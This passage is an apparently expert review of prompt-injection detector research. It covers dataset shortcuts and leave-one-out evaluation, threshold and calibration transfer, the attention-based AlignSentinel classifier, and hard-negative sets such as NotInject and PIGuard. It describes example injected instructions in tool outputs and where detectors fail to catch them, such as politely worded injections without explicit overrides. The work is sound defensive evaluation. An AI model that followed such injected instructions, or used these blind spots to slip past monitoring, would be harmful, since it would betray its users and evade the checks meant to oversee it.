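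Fomin classifies a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the top 50 features are shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 are on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it would be 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

He divides the 14 features into two groups. Eight are about as common in benign prompts as in malicious ones and mainly indicate which dataset a prompt came from. One of these, for example, responds to Enron's email signatures. The other six are clearly more common in malicious prompts, so they look useful for detecting attacks until a particular dataset is left out. The coefficient of one falls to 3% of its original value without Jayavibhav.

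Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Retention measures how much a feature depends on a dataset, so a person still has to examine the feature to judge whether that dependence is a fault.

### Removing the shortcuts

If the shortcut features caused the gap, removing them should improve results on left-out datasets. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. He concludes that other features carry the same information, and that the shortcut analysis is a diagnostic and does not explain the gap. The analysis also concerns the SAE features, while the headline gap comes from a probe on raw activations, which he did not analyze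 in a similar way.

He then tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO performance, points |
|---|---|
| Training that penalizes information about the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best separate datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
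| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap of 8 points or more between LODO and random splits. The average changes were small, but the changes on individual datasets were large. Penalizing dataset information raised performance on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on Mosscap by 9.

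The second remedy is the most informative about the cause. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, whereas removing the 16 that separate datasets raised performance by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. These 16 directions also account for 9.2% of the size of the probe's coefficients, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. The probe therefore uses information that identifies datasets, but the same directions also help it recognize attacks. Fomin attributes the remaining gap to differences between the datasets beyond the specific features he identified. His results are good evidence of how much performance can fall on a new source, but much weaker evidence that shortcuts are the reason.

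### Does pooling the scores lower the AUC?

The AUC of 0.912 comes from ranking the scores of 17 classifiers in one list, which can itself lower the AUC. Suppose one classifier scores an attack 0.3 and a harmless prompt 0.1, while another, tested on a different dataset, scores an attack 0.9 and a harmless prompt 0.6. Each ranks its own two prompts correctly and has an AUC of 1. In the combined list, the attack at 0.3 ranks below the harmless prompt at 0.6, so only three of the four pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75.

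Statisticians know this problem from cross-validation. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling scores from different classifiers can bias the AUC badly downward, and that averaging the AUCs of the separate test sets removes this bias. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), pooled AUCs on randomly generated data were consistently below 0.5, the average expected when there is nothing to learn.

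The mix of labels is one possible cause of this. Leaving out Mosscap lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 41%, while leaving out Enron raises it to 52%. Classifiers whose scores reflect that share would give Mosscap's attacks lower scores and Enron's harmless emails higher ones. Fomin gives both labels equal weight in training, which should remove most of this effect, but the 17 classifiers' scales may still differ for other reasons.

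His results on the SAE features allow a rough check. The pooled AUC is 0.838, which is lower than the average AUC within the mixed datasets, 0.867, as would be expected if pooling reduced it. But the average excludes the single-class datasets, which have no AUC of their own, and the two classifiers have slightly different settings. Pooling may account for a few points, but it can't explain everything, because the AUC within BIPIA, which involves only one classifier, is 0.655. The accuracy losses on individual datasets don't involve pooling either.

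### Whether a threshold carries over

A deployed detector usually applies one threshold to everything it reads, so its operator needs to know whether a threshold chosen on familiar data will work on other data. In Fomin's LODO results, the best threshold ranges from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. "Best" here means the highest F1, which exaggerates the spread because a very low threshold tends to give the highest F1 on a dataset like BIPIA, where nearly every prompt is an attack.

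The threshold also affects how the probe compares with published detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 68% of indirect injections, against 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2, but its FPR was 6.5% and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.4%. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to bring its FPR down to 0.4%, it caught only 20.5% of the injections.

Three other evaluations from 2026 apply one threshold across several datasets. Biswas tests published detectors. Akinrele and Gowda train their own detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, and Goehausen and Sousa evaluate their own product in *Gate AI*.

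| Evaluation | Source of the threshold | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Benchmarks Lie* | Default of 0.5 | 17 datasets, each left out of training | Accuracy from 42.8% to 99.6% |
| Biswas | 1% FPR on deepset's harmless prompts | Direct, indirect and jailbreak attacks | FNR from 1% to 97% |
| Akinrele and Gowda | Best macro-F1 on 149 prompts from the training sources | Three test sets from new sources | RoBERTa's macro-F1 falls from 0.95 to between 0.64 and 0.75 |
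| Goehausen and Sousa | At most 1% FPR over all the test data | New prompts from the 16 training datasets | Recall of 95.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. RoBERTa is a pretrained language model similar to DeBERTa. In the first three evaluations, results vary widely by source. The four evaluations are not fully independent, since all of them use deepset and three use BIPIA.

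Goehausen and Sousa report a much better result, but it comes from five-fold cross-validation, so their detector had trained on other prompts from every test dataset. The comparable figure from Fomin is 0.996, not 0.912. They also ran LODO as a diagnostic and note that the detector scored substantially below the mean on ilion-bench, a dataset with a role-playing structure, when it was left out of training.

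The evaluations differ more on why detectors fail. Biswas distinguishes a badly placed threshold from an inability to separate attacks from harmless text. ProtectAI v2 could not separate them when the injection in a document asked for a change in the form of the output. Its AUC was 0.424, worse than guessing, and its threshold from deepset flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag only 1% of them, the detector missed 99.3% of the attacks.

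A language model that Biswas used as a judge had an AUC of 0.909 on the same attacks, but at its original threshold it missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. He attributes the misses entirely to the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but it might still miss most of them at a false positive rate of 1%, because an AUC of 0.909 is compatible with low recall at that rate.

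Both problems also appear in Akinrele and Gowda's results. On the Qualifire dataset, RoBERTa ranked prompts better than a simpler classifier based on text embeddings and hand-written rules, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.803. Its macro-F1 was lower, at 0.64 against 0.73, which suggests its threshold was poorly set. DeBERTa's recall at 1% FPR fell from 74.4% on familiar sources to 9.8% on Qualifire. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, meaning that scores do not match the actual frequency of attacks, although they did no dedicated calibration study.

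Calibration cannot explain the fall in DeBERTa's recall. This recall is measured at the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms on the test data itself, which favors the detector, as in Liu's tests. Rescaling the scores would not change their order, so it would not change this recall. Recall fell because DeBERTa gave too many harmless prompts higher scores than most of the attacks.

Calibration matters when people read a score as a probability. About 80% of the inputs that a well-calibrated detector scores near 0.8 are attacks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups inputs by score and averages the difference between the mean score and the actual share of attacks in each group. Biswas shows that this average can be low even when a detector misses attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an error of only 0.062 on a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Scoring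 all 60 attacks at zero could have added at most 60/838, or 0.072, to the error.

On the attacks alone, Biswas calculates an error of 0.907, which means the average attack scored about 0.09. This is a serious weakness for anyone using the default threshold. The error reflects more than calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a positive error on this measure if some attacks were hard to distinguish from harmless text. His finding that detectors are almost certain when they miss an attack also needs careful interpretation. His thresholds lie between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack must score below 0.028. He acknowledges this and adds that the average missed attack scored well below the threshold.

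Goehausen and Sousa report a calibration error of 0.0081, but they measured it on pooled data from their familiar datasets, so it does not indicate how the scores would behave on a new source. Even among these datasets, one threshold did not suit every source. On BIPIA, F1 was 80.2% at the common threshold and 91.9% at a threshold chosen for BIPIA, still with no false alarms, so the common threshold had been too strict there. On ilion-bench, a new threshold raised F1 from 74.6% to 83.6%, but with an FPR of 7.9%. Goehausen and Sousa warn that both improvements are somewhat optimistic because they chose the new thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. The BIPIA sample also has only 125 prompts.

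## AlignSentinel: telling misaligned instructions from aligned ones

Moving a detector to a new source changes the format, topics and attacks at once. Jia and colleagues, at Duke University and NVIDIA, studied one difference that most benchmarks leave out, the instructions that often appear in harmless text. Their detector, AlignSentinel, compares each input with the task and sorts it into three classes instead of two. It makes almost no errors on their own benchmark, but how much this result means depends on how they built the benchmark and what information the competing detectors received.

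### Why legitimate instructions set off detectors

If every attack in a training set contains an instruction and no harmless example does, a classifier can learn to flag any instruction. It will then do well on a test set of the same kind but will also flag harmless instructions, such as a grammar checker's advice. Akhi's classifier learned to flag encoded text in the same way.

Jia and colleagues argue that the best-known benchmarks encourage this mistake, because they contain attacks and plain information but no legitimate instructions. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of defenses for agents, makes the same criticism and adds that most third-party instructions an agent meets in practice are helpful, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. An agent that never received this request might fail to complete the purchase. Wallace and colleagues saw the same danger when training models.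 A model that never followed lower-priority instructions would resist injections but lose much of its usefulness.

Legitimate instructions cause only some false alarms. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks to collect 339 harmless tool outputs. At their default thresholds, the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them and ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1%, although the flagged outputs contained no instructions. A typical one confirmed a password change, and PIGuard gave it the maximum score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so the unfamiliar format of tool outputs is a more likely cause. Training on legitimate instructions might not fix this.

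### The three classes and the data

An input x is misaligned, aligned or non-instruction depending on its relation to s, the higher-priority instruction that sets the task. If x is a user prompt, s is the system prompt, and if x is a tool response, s is the user prompt.

Jia and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write examples of all three classes. They chose eight domains (coding, entertainment, language, messaging, shopping, social media, teaching and web) and created ten agents per domain, each with its own function and system prompt.

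For direct injection, GPT-4o wrote ten user prompts per agent and a list of constraints to place in the agent's system prompt. It then wrote several versions of each constraint, including one that agreed with the original and one that opposed it. The researchers told it to vary the length of these two versions and reuse as few of the original's words as possible. This is sensible because a classifier could otherwise learn to label any text that repeats the system prompt as aligned. Adding the agreeing version to a user prompt gives an aligned input, and adding the opposing version gives a misaligned one.

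For indirect injection, each agent has a tool. GPT-4o wrote a user query and two tool responses, one purely factual and one that adds safe, helpful instructions to the same or similar information. To create misaligned responses, the researchers had GPT-4o separately generate batches of malicious instructions related to the agent's function. They then appended these instructions to harmless responses or replaced some or all of the text with them.

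The table gives one paraphrased example of each kind. The coding assistant's system prompt forbids infinite loops and unhandled exceptions. The coupon assistant's user asked about today's fashion promotions on the shopping site Shopee.

| Class | User prompt to the coding assistant | Tool response to the coupon assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Non-instruction | A request for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime | Details of a 20% discount and some free-shipping vouchers |
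| Aligned | The same request, with a reminder to avoid endless loops | The same details, with advice to look for discount codes on product pages |
| Misaligned | The same request, with a remark that the code may contain infinite loops and unhandled exceptions | The same details, with a request to list expensive items on the wish lists of people nearby |

The full benchmark has 48,000 examples:

| | Misaligned | Aligned | Non-instruction | Total |
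|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5,569 | 2,431 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Indirect | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

In the direct half, the three classes are really a request alone, a request with an agreeing constraint, and a request with an opposing one. A request alone, such as one for a Python function, is plainly an instruction, and it is consistent with a coding assistant's task. Wallace and colleagues would call it aligned, as they do a customer's request to a car-sales bot for the best family car in a given price range. In their table of counts, Jia and colleagues call this class "hierarchy-independent", which fits better.

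The opposing constraint in the table is also weak, because it permits infinite loops without requiring them. Code that avoids them satisfies both the developer and the user, so there is no conflict under Guo and colleagues' rule, which tests whether a response can be acceptable at every level.

### From attention weights to a class

AlignSentinel uses the attention weights of the language model that performs the task. For each token the model processes, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The task s comes before the input x, so each head gives every token of x a weight for every token of s. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 such weights for each pair of tokens.

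The detector works in these steps:

1. It runs the model on the conversation and keeps the weights from tokens of x to tokens of s. With L layers and H heads, these form an array of size L × H × |x| × |s|, where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens.
2. For token i of x and token j of s, it collects the weights from all layers and heads into one vector, zᵢⱼ, which has L·H numbers.
3. It combines the vectors for all pairs into a single vector of fixed size.
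4. A small neural network turns that vector into three probabilities, one per class.

The two versions of AlignSentinel differ in the third step. The first, Avg-first, simply averages:

z̄ = (1 / (|x|·|s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

and computes the class probabilities as ŷ = softmax(f(z̄)), where f is the network and softmax turns its three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The second, Enc-first, passes each zᵢⱼ through an encoder, which is the first part of the network, and averages the results:

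hᵢⱼ = g(zᵢⱼ),  h̄ = (1 / (|x|·|s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ.

The rest of the network then classifies h̄.

The order matters because averaging hides isolated peaks. For example, if a single head gives two pairs of tokens weights of 0.30 and 0.00 in one input and 0.15 and 0.15 in another, both inputs average 0.15 and Avg-first cannot tell them apart. With an encoder that returns the amount by which a weight exceeds 0.20, and zero otherwise, Enc-first gets 0.10 and 0 for the first input, which average 0.05, and an average of 0 for the second. Enc-first can therefore detect a few unusual tokens in a long tool response, which is the form an injection often takes.

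It needs more computation to do this. A 2,000-token tool response and a 50-token request make 100,000 token pairs, or about 102 million attention weights in a model with 1,024 heads. Avg-first reduces these to 1,024 numbers before passing them to the network, but Enc-first runs its encoder once for each pair.

As Jia and colleagues point out, averaging gives every input a vector of the same dimension, but it does not put the values on the same scale. Each head's weights from one token add up to at most 1, so their average over the tokens of s cannot exceed 1/|s|. That limit is 0.1 for a 10-token task and 0.01 for a 100-token task. A network trained on long system prompts may therefore give wrong results for a short one, whatever the input contains.

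Jia and colleagues report that attention from misaligned inputs to the task is weaker than attention from inputs in the other two classes. In their example, a user wants coupons for Nike shoes. The injected text in the misaligned version replaces the coupon information entirely, so the weaker attention might reflect only the change of subject. A constraint in a user prompt that opposes a rule is a harder case, because both concern the same subject.

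### Near-zero errors on new agents

In each domain, Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel on eight agents and tested it on the other two. The test agents have different functions from the training agents, and GPT-4o wrote their prompts and injections separately, so no text appears in both the training and test sets. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, neither version of AlignSentinel had a false positive or false negative rate above 1% in any domain, for direct or indirect injection.

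In a second table, Avg-first has an average FPR of 2% and an average FNR of 4% for indirect injection on the same model. The results by domain cannot average to these figures, and the paper does not explain the difference, though both sets of figures are low. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the averages reach 3% for FPR and 5% for FNR.

The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. Each agent has ten user prompts, so the 200 plain requests in a domain's direct test set are only 20 distinct requests repeated under different system prompts.

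The researchers compared AlignSentinel with five other detectors. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's classifier, which appears in several of the earlier tests. DataSentinel prompts a specially trained model to repeat a secret key and flags the input if the model fails to do so. AttentionTracker uses attention weights, as AlignSentinel does, but averages them over a few selected heads and applies a threshold. A method from Abdelnabi and colleagues classifies the change in a model's activations when the input is added to the task. The last detector, from Chen and colleagues, is a DeBERTa classifier that uses only the input text.

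The table averages the published error rates over the eight domains.

| Detector | Receives the task | Trained on this benchmark | Direct: FPR / FNR | Indirect: FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | No | No | under 1% / 98% | 0% / 89% |
| DataSentinel | No | No | 49% / 49% | 14% / 16% |
| AttentionTracker | Yes | No | under 1% / 80% | 9% / 15% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 18% / 27% | 20% / 24% |
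| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | 13% / 17% | under 1% / 5% |
| AlignSentinel, either version | Yes | Yes | under 1% / under 1% | under 1% / under 1% |

AlignSentinel clearly does best, but the other detectors' error rates mostly don't fit the pattern the comparison was meant to show, which is that they treat every instruction as an attack. Given the class sizes, a detector that flagged every aligned input and no non-instruction input would have an FPR of about 24% in the direct test and exactly 50% in the indirect one. In the indirect test, only DataSentinel comes near 50%, with 48% in entertainment and 46% in language.

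DataSentinel's false alarms in the direct test have a different source. In coding, it flagged 165 of 250 harmless prompts (66%). Only 50 of the 250 are aligned, so at least 115 of the false alarms were on plain requests. A detector that measures distraction might understandably flag a plain request, which is itself an instruction, but these false alarms have little to do with the difference between aligned and misaligned constraints.

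Two of the other detectors had the opposite of the supposed fault because of how the researchers trained them. The researchers retrained the classifiers of Abdelnabi and of Chen on the new benchmark, with aligned and non-instruction inputs together in the harmless class, so neither was still trained to detect every instruction. The obvious missing experiment is to train the same detector once with aligned instructions in its training data and once without them.

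### What Prompt Guard 2 was built to find

Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 95% of the direct attacks in every domain and 70% to 100% of the indirect ones. It also flagged almost none of the 1,600 aligned tool responses in the test, so Jia and colleagues are wrong to describe all five competitors as designed to classify any input with an instruction as malicious.

The reason, according to Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, is that the classifier calls a prompt malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The first version of Prompt Guard also had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". A tool response with a polite request for other shoppers' wish lists contains no explicit override, so it is benign by the card's standard.

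Results on other attacks support this reading. Liu set the same classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. The classifier caught 69.4% of injections in one AgentDojo test and 57.9% on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, but only 10.4% on BIPIA, where many injections are ordinary requests. Meta reports catching 97.5% of the jailbreaks in a private set at the same false positive rate.

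The threshold may also explain some of the misses. Prompt Guard 2 had a false positive rate near zero on the new benchmark, which leaves room for a lower threshold, and Meta recommends fine-tuning on an application's own data. Jia and colleagues don't mention making either adjustment to the baseline. Their result is a good reason not to expect Prompt Guard 2 to catch politely worded injections, but it isn't evidence that detectors flag legitimate instructions.

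### A text classifier that never sees the task

Chen and colleagues' classifier is the most informative comparison because it was trained on the same examples as AlignSentinel but receives only x. The class also depends on s, so the classifier should be at a disadvantage.

The text classifier's disadvantage is small in the indirect test. Its error rates were zero to two decimal places in four of the eight domains (language, messaging, teaching and web). Its FPR never exceeded 3%, even though half of the harmless responses contained instructions, but it missed 17% of the attacks in both coding and entertainment. The classifier can usually identify the class of a tool response from its text, without comparing it with the task.

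A likely reason is how the data was generated. One prompt to GPT-4o produced both the aligned and factual responses, while a separate request produced the malicious instructions. Some misaligned responses also contain only the injected instruction. A classifier can use differences in tone, subject or structure to tell the two sources apart, much as a classifier trained on pooled datasets can recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Malicious requests may also sound malicious, which is a legitimate cue, but using it doesn't require comparing the instruction with the user's task.

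The task matters more in the direct test because GPT-4o wrote the agreeing and opposing constraints in response to the same request, and both were added to the same kind of user prompt. The text classifier's average FPR rose to 13% and its FNR to 17%, and it missed 72% of attacks in teaching. AlignSentinel stayed under 1% on both measures, which is the paper's best evidence that attention weights capture the relation between an input and its task.

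A stricter test would pair the same text with two tasks, so that it is aligned with one and misaligned with the other. Jia and colleagues wrote each tool response for a particular query and do not report such a test.

Access to the task does not by itself improve detection. The activation method of Abdelnabi and colleagues receives the task and was trained on the same data, but it did much worse than the text classifier on indirect injections. Liu tested Sheltron, a detector with an optional slot for the user's goal. Filling the slot, a use that the model's documentation does not cover, raised Sheltron's FPR on AgentDojo's harmless outputs from 10.6% to 26.0% and lowered the share of injections it caught at a 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. Liu also gave the user's request to two language-model judges, which caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks but under 15% on BIPIA.

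### Two classes do almost as well as three

Jia and colleagues credit part of AlignSentinel's success to treating aligned instructions as a separate, third class. They argue that this helps the classifier because aligned and misaligned instructions can use similar words. They tested this with a two-class version of Avg-first, which puts aligned and non-instruction inputs in the same class.

On tool responses, the average FPR was about 1.3% with two classes and 0.5% with three. That is roughly 40 false alarms compared with 16 over the 3,200 harmless responses in the test. Missed attacks fell from about 12 to about 8, also out of 3,200. The largest change was in teaching, where the FPR fell from 4% to 1%.

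The difference is in the direction the argument implies, but it is small, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs. Even the two-class version did far better than most of the competitors, so that advantage must come from the attention features and from training data that includes legitimate instructions, rather than from the third class.

Most of AlignSentinel's mistakes come from confusing the two harmless classes. In one test on new domains, Avg-first on Llama-3.1-8B had an FPR of zero and an FNR of 4%, but put only 90% of inputs in the correct class. Given the benchmark's class sizes, about one in six harmless responses must have gone into the wrong harmless class. Jia and colleagues note that these errors don't affect an operator whose system lets both classes through.

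### Data from new domains and other benchmarks

AlignSentinel also reports two harder tests. The first trains the classifier on four domains and tests it on the other four. The second trains it on all eight domains and tests it on data from other people. The ranges below cover the three underlying models and, for the first test, training on either set of four domains.

| Test data | Avg-first: FPR / FNR | Enc-first: FPR / FNR |
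|---|---|---|
| New domains, direct | 0–2% / 0–1% | 0–2% / 0–1% |
| New domains, indirect | 0–8% / 0–4% | 0–3% / 0–2% |
| IHEval, rule following | 2–8% / 10–16% | 1–6% / 4–10% |
| IHEval, tool use | 0% / 0–3% | 0% / 0% |
| OpenPromptInjection | 3–15% / 0% | 0–6% / 0–5% |

New domains add few errors. The topics and agents change, but GPT-4o still writes the data from the same instructions and builds the same three versions. Errors increase more on test data from other sources, especially IHEval's rule-following tasks and, for false alarms, OpenPromptInjection. Enc-first usually generalizes better than Avg-first.

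AlignSentinel uses *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was new at the time and was designed to test language models, not detectors. Its 3,538 examples across nine tasks test whether a model obeys the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. In the rule-following tasks, the system message sets a format for the answer, and the user's message either leaves that format unchanged or asks for an incompatible one. In the tool-use tasks, the conflicting instruction is in a tool's output.

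Missed conflicts matter in these tasks because models often fail to follow the system's instructions when a conflict occurs. In the single-turn version, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.1% on following the system's format without a conflict and 14.5% with one. Stating the order of priority in the prompt did not notably improve results for the models they tried it on. AlignSentinel, which uses the same Llama model's attention weights, missed 9% or 10% of the rule-following conflicts.

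Jia and colleagues suggest that the difference in system prompts explains the errors. An IHEval system prompt may consist of a single constraint, such as a ban on commas, while their own system prompts describe an agent and add several layers of rules. Prompt length could also contribute by affecting the averaged weights, although they did not test this.

IHEval's "aligned" setting does not test tolerance for legitimate instructions. In the rule-following tasks, an aligned user message is an ordinary query, such as a request for a business proposal, with no constraint added. In the tool-use tasks, an aligned output is a passage of text or a list of usernames. These are all non-instruction inputs under AlignSentinel's definitions as the benchmark applies them. A detector that flagged every instruction in a tool output could therefore get a perfect score on the tool-use tasks.

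OpenPromptInjection, which combines seven language tasks with five types of attack, has the same gap. The 15% FPR comes from Avg-first on Llama-3.1-8B. It is identical for all five attack types because the harmless inputs do not change, so it counts as a single measurement. The researchers sampled 100 examples. If there were also 100 harmless inputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. These false alarms were on plain task data.

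No outside test included a legitimate instruction added to a tool output. The evidence that AlignSentinel can tell aligned instructions from misaligned ones therefore comes from text that GPT-4o wrote for the same benchmark used to train the classifier. The outside tests show that AlignSentinel can often detect a conflicting instruction in unfamiliar material. They all used fixed attacks except for one adaptive test, which raised AlignSentinel's FNR to between 5% and 8%.

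### Instructions that fit the task but cause harm

The definition classifies an instruction by its relation to the task and does not mention harm. Suppose a user asks for discounts on shoes, and a dishonest seller's listing tells the assistant to recommend a particular link. Recommending the link is consistent with finding discounts, so the instruction looks aligned even if the link leads to a fraudulent shop. Wallace and colleagues' example of an aligned instruction on a web page has a milder version of this problem. The page invites the reader to click for a basketball score, and whether clicking is safe depends on where the link goes.

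One could reply that the user's real task is to find a genuine discount, so the seller's instruction is misaligned after all. The definition would then hold, but a detector could not apply it just by comparing x and s, because the words of the request and the listing may be the same whether or not the seller is honest. The detector would also need information about the seller.

The benchmark cannot show how AlignSentinel handles harmful instructions that fit the task, because Jia and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the aligned instructions in tool responses safe and helpful. AlignSentinel also compares a tool response only with the user prompt, so it doesn't check whether an instruction that agrees with the user's request breaks one of the developer's rules.

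Conversely, the definition also has trouble with instructions that conflict with the task but do no harm. In one of IHEval's tool-use tasks, the user wants a web page translated into Spanish, and the page contains an instruction to solve a math problem. The model should translate that instruction along with the rest of the page. Zhang and colleagues call such instructions intrinsic, because they belong to the page, and distinguish them from instructions an attacker has injected.

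Wallace and colleagues go further and argue that tasks like summarizing have no aligned instructions, since the model should summarize the text whatever it contains. A model can follow this rule by ignoring an instruction and still processing the document, but a detector that drops whatever it flags would discard the whole document. AlignSentinel flagged nearly every conflicting page in IHEval's tool-use tasks, which counts as a success in the test, but a user who wanted a math worksheet translated would not have received it.

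## Harmless text that contains the words of an attack

Detectors also flag harmless text that shares some vocabulary with attacks. Since 2024, researchers have collected such text, known as hard negatives, to measure this over-defense, and have added more of it to training data to reduce the false alarms. The added examples help a great deal on test prompts that resemble them, but much less on other prompts.

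### NotInject and PIGuard

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of 339 harmless prompts called NotInject. To find words typical of attacks, they ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, starting with the most frequent. For each word w they then calculated

Δr(w) = R_benign(w) − R_malicious(w).

A word ranked 50th among attacks and 3,000th among ordinary prompts would have a rank difference of 2,950 and be a likely trigger word. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked by hand that all were harmless.

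The table gives their results for detectors available in 2024 and for PIGuard, which they trained. The ordinary prompts and the attacks come from other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
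| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on it. Llama Guard 3 scores nearly 100%, though it misses most attacks. Li and Liu are therefore misleading when they describe ProtectAI v2's 56.6% accuracy on NotInject as close to random guessing.

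The first three detectors also flagged most ordinary prompts, so trigger words cannot be their only problem. The difference between the two false-positive rates is a better guide to the effect of the words. It is 26 to 30 percentage points for each of the first four detectors, though the two sets of prompts differ in more than vocabulary.

PIGuard, which Li and Liu first called InjecGuard, is a DeBERTa-v3 classifier trained on about 77,000 examples, nearly all from 20 public datasets. After initial training, Li and Liu gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the classifier from scratch with these prompts added to the training data.

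The FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while recall rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the new prompts lowered the FPR only to 31.9%. Some of the original bias came from 435 generated attacks that Li and Liu had added to cover formats such as JSON and spreadsheets, which had raised the FPR from 24.8% to 35.7%. Similarly, 24 attacks were enough to make Akhi's classifier flag harmless encoded prompts.

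Li and Liu present the method as independent of NotInject, since it uses the classifier's errors to find its words. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training prompts and NotInject, using the same prompt template. On ordinary harmless prompts, which came from other sources, the FPR fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%. Part of the much larger gain on NotInject may therefore come from training on text in GPT-4o-mini's style.

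### What later tests found

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *PIGuard* and reported that their model surpassed the best existing one by 30.4%. The preprint's figure of 30.8% is a relative gain over ProtectAI v2, then the best open model. The average of the three accuracies was 63.8% for ProtectAI v2 and 83.5% for the new model, a difference of about 20 points.

That lead did not carry over to agents. Liu (not the Liu who co-wrote *InjecGuard*) found that PIGuard's false alarms on harmless tool outputs would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. Much of the problem came from the format of the text. Removing the field names from tool outputs cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall, and stripping the markup from software documentation cut it from 24.6% to 5.6%. NotInject measures sensitivity to words, so a good score on it does not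 rule out false alarms caused by format.

Liu also set PIGuard's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on each benchmark. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, the best result of 15 detectors, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which explains the high BIPIA result. None of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test appear in that data, but they come from the same source as the attacks that do.

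PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in the tool outputs of τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other attacks, so training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it in this unfamiliar setting.

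Some newer detectors avoid PIGuard's false alarms. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and caught 82.2% of the injections there at a 1% false positive rate. It caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA.

Some kinds of model also now produce fewer false positives on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety classifiers, and the worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But these classifiers look for unsafe content in general, so a low FPR on NotInject does not show that they can detect injections.

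A low FPR can also come from training on NotInject itself. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on BIPIA and on emails from an attack contest, and it flagged 65.2% of NotInject. Adding NotInject prompts to the training data lowered the FPR to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730. The test doesn't measure whether the classifier would also let through harmless security-related prompts from another source.

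### Hard negatives in PIDS-Bench

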